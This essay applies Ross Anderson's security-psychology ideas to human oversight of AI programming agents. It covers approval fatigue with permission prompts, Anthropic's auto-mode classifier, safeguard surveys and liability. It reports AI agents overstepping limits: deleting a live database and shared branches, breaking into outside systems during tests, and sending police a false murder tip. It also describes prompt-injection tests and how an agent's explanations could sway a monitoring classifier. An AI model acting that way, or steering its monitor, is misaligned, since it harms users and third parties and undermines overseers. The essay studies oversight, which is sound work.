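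In 2020 Anderson was doubtful about self-driving cars. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was running a service in 50 square miles of Phoenix. It did not operate in rain, and people in a control centre monitored it in real time. Anderson thought the main obstacle was other road users, because driving down a narrow street means constantly negotiating with them through nods, waves and eye contact. He wondered whether a car that could drive anywhere was possible without artificial general intelligence.

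He underestimated what a more limited service could achieve. Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The gap ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so its past record may be a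 poor guide to how safe the current ones are.

Some of Anderson's specific worries have held up better. He had written that roadworks confuse lane-keeping systems, and had asked whether a self-driving car could even detect a police officer's signal to stop. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

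Waymo's crash record is good evidence that a car can be safe without a person ready to take over. It is weaker evidence about what a safety driver adds, because nobody has compared the same cars with and without one, and companies remove the driver only when they think the software is ready. Removing the driver from Uber's 2018 car would have removed the last chance of saving Herzberg. A car sold or hired to the public should not depend on a safety driver, but having one still makes sense in testing if the car can brake by itself and someone checks that the driver is watching.

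Waymo still uses people, with remote staff who can help when a car runs into trouble. That may be a better use of them than having them watch a road for hours in case the software fails. Anderson wrote that we want people to do the work that needs judgment and machines to do the boring parts, but that this is harder to arrange than it looks. "Often people end up being the machine's servants," he wrote. Uber had the software drive and gave the driver the boring job of monitoring it.

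## Permission prompts in AI agents

Programming with an AI agent can divide the work in a similar way, with the agent writing the software and the person checking its steps. The person often does this through permission prompts, which are requests the agent shows before it takes an action. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked every user by default before each command and each change to a file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The agent displays the command and waits for the user to approve it, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

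The agent waits for an answer, so the user, unlike the Uber driver, has time to react. The difficulty is the number of requests. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a single job, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of prompts.

### Why people stop reading

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue.

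Anderson was writing about pop-ups and passwords, but his chapter suggests two reasons people may approve an agent's requests without reading them: habitual clicking and the compliance budget. If an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to read properly, reading them all takes about 33 minutes a day. Few people will keep that up when they rarely find anything wrong.

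Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point avoided permission prompts by switching off the checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The same users are much more likely to say no when Claude shows them a plan for a whole job, and they reject 39% of plans. This rate doesn't measure safety, since users may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. But a plan comes once, before the work starts, and concerns something the user cares about, which may be why people read it.

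### What an approval rate cannot prove

Most permission requests are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose three people review an agent's 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 10 of 10 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
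| Refuses often, but always the wrong requests | 700 | 0 of 10 | 93% |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the useless one differ by a tenth of a percentage point, and the reviewer who matches Anthropic's 93% approval rate stops no harmful requests. The useful measures are the share of harmful requests a reviewer stops and the share of harmless ones the reviewer refuses by mistake.

Anthropic measured the first of these in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones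 who clicked quickly from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a programmer protecting her employer's customer records might do better. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was comparing people with a product that it wanted to make the default. The dangerous command appeared in the same box as the harmless ones, which is the design that Anderson warned against, so people might do better with a good prompt. Still, a reviewer who misses six out of seven dangerous commands provides little protection.

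### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, the agent may read files and edit those in the current project without a check, since the user can review and undo the edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks it again, this time reasoning before deciding. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

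The second look cuts false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5%, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the share the classifier missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. If the two-step rates held for the 10,000 imaginary requests, auto mode would stop about eight of the 10 harmful ones and block about 40 harmless ones. Reviewers like the paid testers would stop one or two of the harmful ones. The estimate for auto mode is rough because 52 cases is a small sample.

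Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in the testers' experiment and let 116 through. The testers caught six of those, so having the testers check the commands the classifier allowed would have added little.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans in August 2026, with large companies to follow. It had conceded in a March post that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

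### What products use and what researchers study

In a survey published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues examined 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins, and sorted the safeguards that involve users into five kinds.

| Safeguard | What the user does | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Sets which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Approval during the work | Approves or refuses actions one at a time | 5 | 15 |
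| Written policies | Writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | Marks sources of data as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Nothing: software compares each action with the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

They conclude that agent security is fundamentally a problem of how people and agents interact. A user who types "fix this bug" has not said whether the agent may touch the live database, and no model, however capable, can work out a preference that the user never expressed. A model that guards another model may also be vulnerable to the same attack. They therefore think people have to take part, but that the current ways of doing so are bad and researchers have neglected them.

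Anthropic's results support the point about missing preferences. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The survey's claim that no product relies on a model alone to judge an action's safety is out of date. In auto mode, no person sees an action that the classifier allows, and OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Auto mode also checks actions against what the user asked for, which is close to the intent anchoring that Wang and colleagues did not find in any product.

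They also treat the popularity of prompts among companies as evidence that human approval works. Anderson's account of the banks suggests that companies may instead use prompts because they are cheap to build and make the user responsible for the outcome. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, because it counts safeguards without measuring how much harm each one prevents.

### Anderson's remedies applied to agents

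An agent could apply Anderson's remedy for slips by making the user type a database's name before the agent deletes it, instead of pressing the same key that approves a spelling correction. GitHub, a website where programmers store code, already requires something similar when a person deletes a project. None of the agents described here is known to do this for dangerous commands in general. The extra step has to stay rare, or it will become a habit too. Something also has to separate dangerous requests from routine ones, and a dangerous command misclassified as routine will look safer than it would if every request used the same prompt.

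Warnings can also be more specific. A user learns far more from "This will delete 14 branches that your colleagues use" than from the bare command. Anthropic's software already collects some facts of this kind, such as whether a command could discard unsaved work and whether code is about to go to a public site. Auto mode gives these facts to the classifier, and a prompt could also show them to the user. The software would sometimes get the consequences wrong, and a false reassurance could be worse than a bare command. Half of users still went ahead when browser warnings were improved, so better prompts would probably not be enough by themselves.

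Products differ widely in their defaults. Wang and colleagues contrast Codex, which runs in a sealed-off environment without network access, with Aider, which has no such barrier. Auto mode by default trusts only the project the user is working on. Strict defaults make agents less useful, because a job that needs to download something fails until the user changes a setting. If that happens often, people turn the protection off, as Claude Code's users did with the prompts.

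The surest remedy is to remove an agent's access instead of asking the user to approve its actions. A user who never gave the agent access to the live database cannot approve its deletion by mistake. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database, which Wang and colleagues trace to settings that let it change live data during development work. Sixteen of the 21 products let users limit what the agent can reach, but each click on "always allow" tends to loosen these limits, and only two products had any way to tighten them again.

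Auto mode also bans a few actions. The classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Isolating the agent completely is safer, but Anthropic calls it "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new ability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

### Who pays when oversight fails

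If a programmer approves an AI agent's command that destroys her employer's data, the employer bears the loss and she may be blamed. The agent's maker can point to a record that she clicked "approve". This could become the kind of liability dumping Anderson suspected in the banks' advice on phishing. That is an inference, however, and a contract or a court might divide the loss differently.

Auto mode weakens the maker's excuse, because the maker's own classifier let the action through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so a user who relied on auto mode there might get the blame anyway. The company also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The safety results also favor auto mode, but they come mostly from the company that profits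 from it. Auditors hired by AI companies would have a similar conflict of interest.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override it and stop it, but the article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, but a programming agent would usually fall outside the rule. The rule was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest.

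Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, had already criticised such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. The rules then create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty systems by blaming the person in charge. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. For a permission prompt, that evidence would be the share of harmful requests stopped, and a rate of 13.6% would be hard to defend.

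Sometimes an AI agent's actions harm people who are never asked to approve them. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic had banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but had not told the model to avoid forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

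The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact".

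This fits Anderson's rule about Alice and Bob. Anthropic controlled the test, but the police would have wasted time on a false lead and the victim's family might have had false hope. A permission prompt might not have helped, since a reviewer clicking through one random web page after another could easily have missed one form. Blocking all form submissions would have prevented this. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it is sure its monitoring catches such behaviour. That protects outsiders, but it rules out tests that need the real web.

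### Does the comparison with security hold?

No published work appears to explicitly apply Anderson's psychology chapter to AI oversight. Wang and colleagues come closest in subject but do not cite the book. The comparison therefore needs checking, starting with whether AI oversight involves an attacker.

Often no attacker is involved when an AI agent does something harmful. Anthropic's list of past incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared project, and another that tried to alter a live database. The company attributes these to overeager agents. Such mistakes are closer to the chance errors that safety engineers study than to phishing. In more serious cases, Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic calls these actions misaligned, but it also found that the models kept trying to solve the exercise and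 never tried to hide what they had done.

Agents do face a real attacker when someone plants instructions in a web page or file for them to read. Anthropic commissioned a test with 720 such attempts on each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Even with no checks at all, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models rather than auto mode, and a bank could not make its customers that hard to fool.

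A bank's customer can ignore every email that claims to come from the bank and phone the bank instead, but the user of an AI agent often has to rely on the agent's own explanation of what a command does and why it is needed. Anthropic keeps these explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot "talk the classifier into making a bad call". When Anthropic tried including them, along with the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions. Human reviewers usually read the explanation first. Hiding it would remove its influence on them, but many would not understand the command without it.

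However, a company can retrain an AI model, which nobody can do to a fraudster. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but accepts that training alone is not yet enough. Retraining could backfire if a company rewarded an agent for getting approvals, because the agent might learn to propose things that look acceptable to a tired reviewer.

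In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope doubts that intuitions from computer security apply to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He argues that most fields are not like computer security and that machine learning is an especially poor match. He adds that nobody would raise a child to have good values by treating the child as a security threat. This is a good objection to assuming that every AI system is an enemy. It is a weaker objection to Anderson's advice about prompts, because people click through requests out of habit whether the danger comes from a thief, a bug or an AI agent that does more than it was asked.

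The security practitioner who writes as elspood takes the opposite view in *Security Mindset* (2022), which draws lessons for AI alignment from more than 20 years of work on software failures. In elspood's experience, the best predictor of defects in a company's software was what its leaders had an incentive to care about. This is one person's judgment, but it agrees with what Anderson saw in the banks. It would apply to an AI company even if its models never behaved like attackers.
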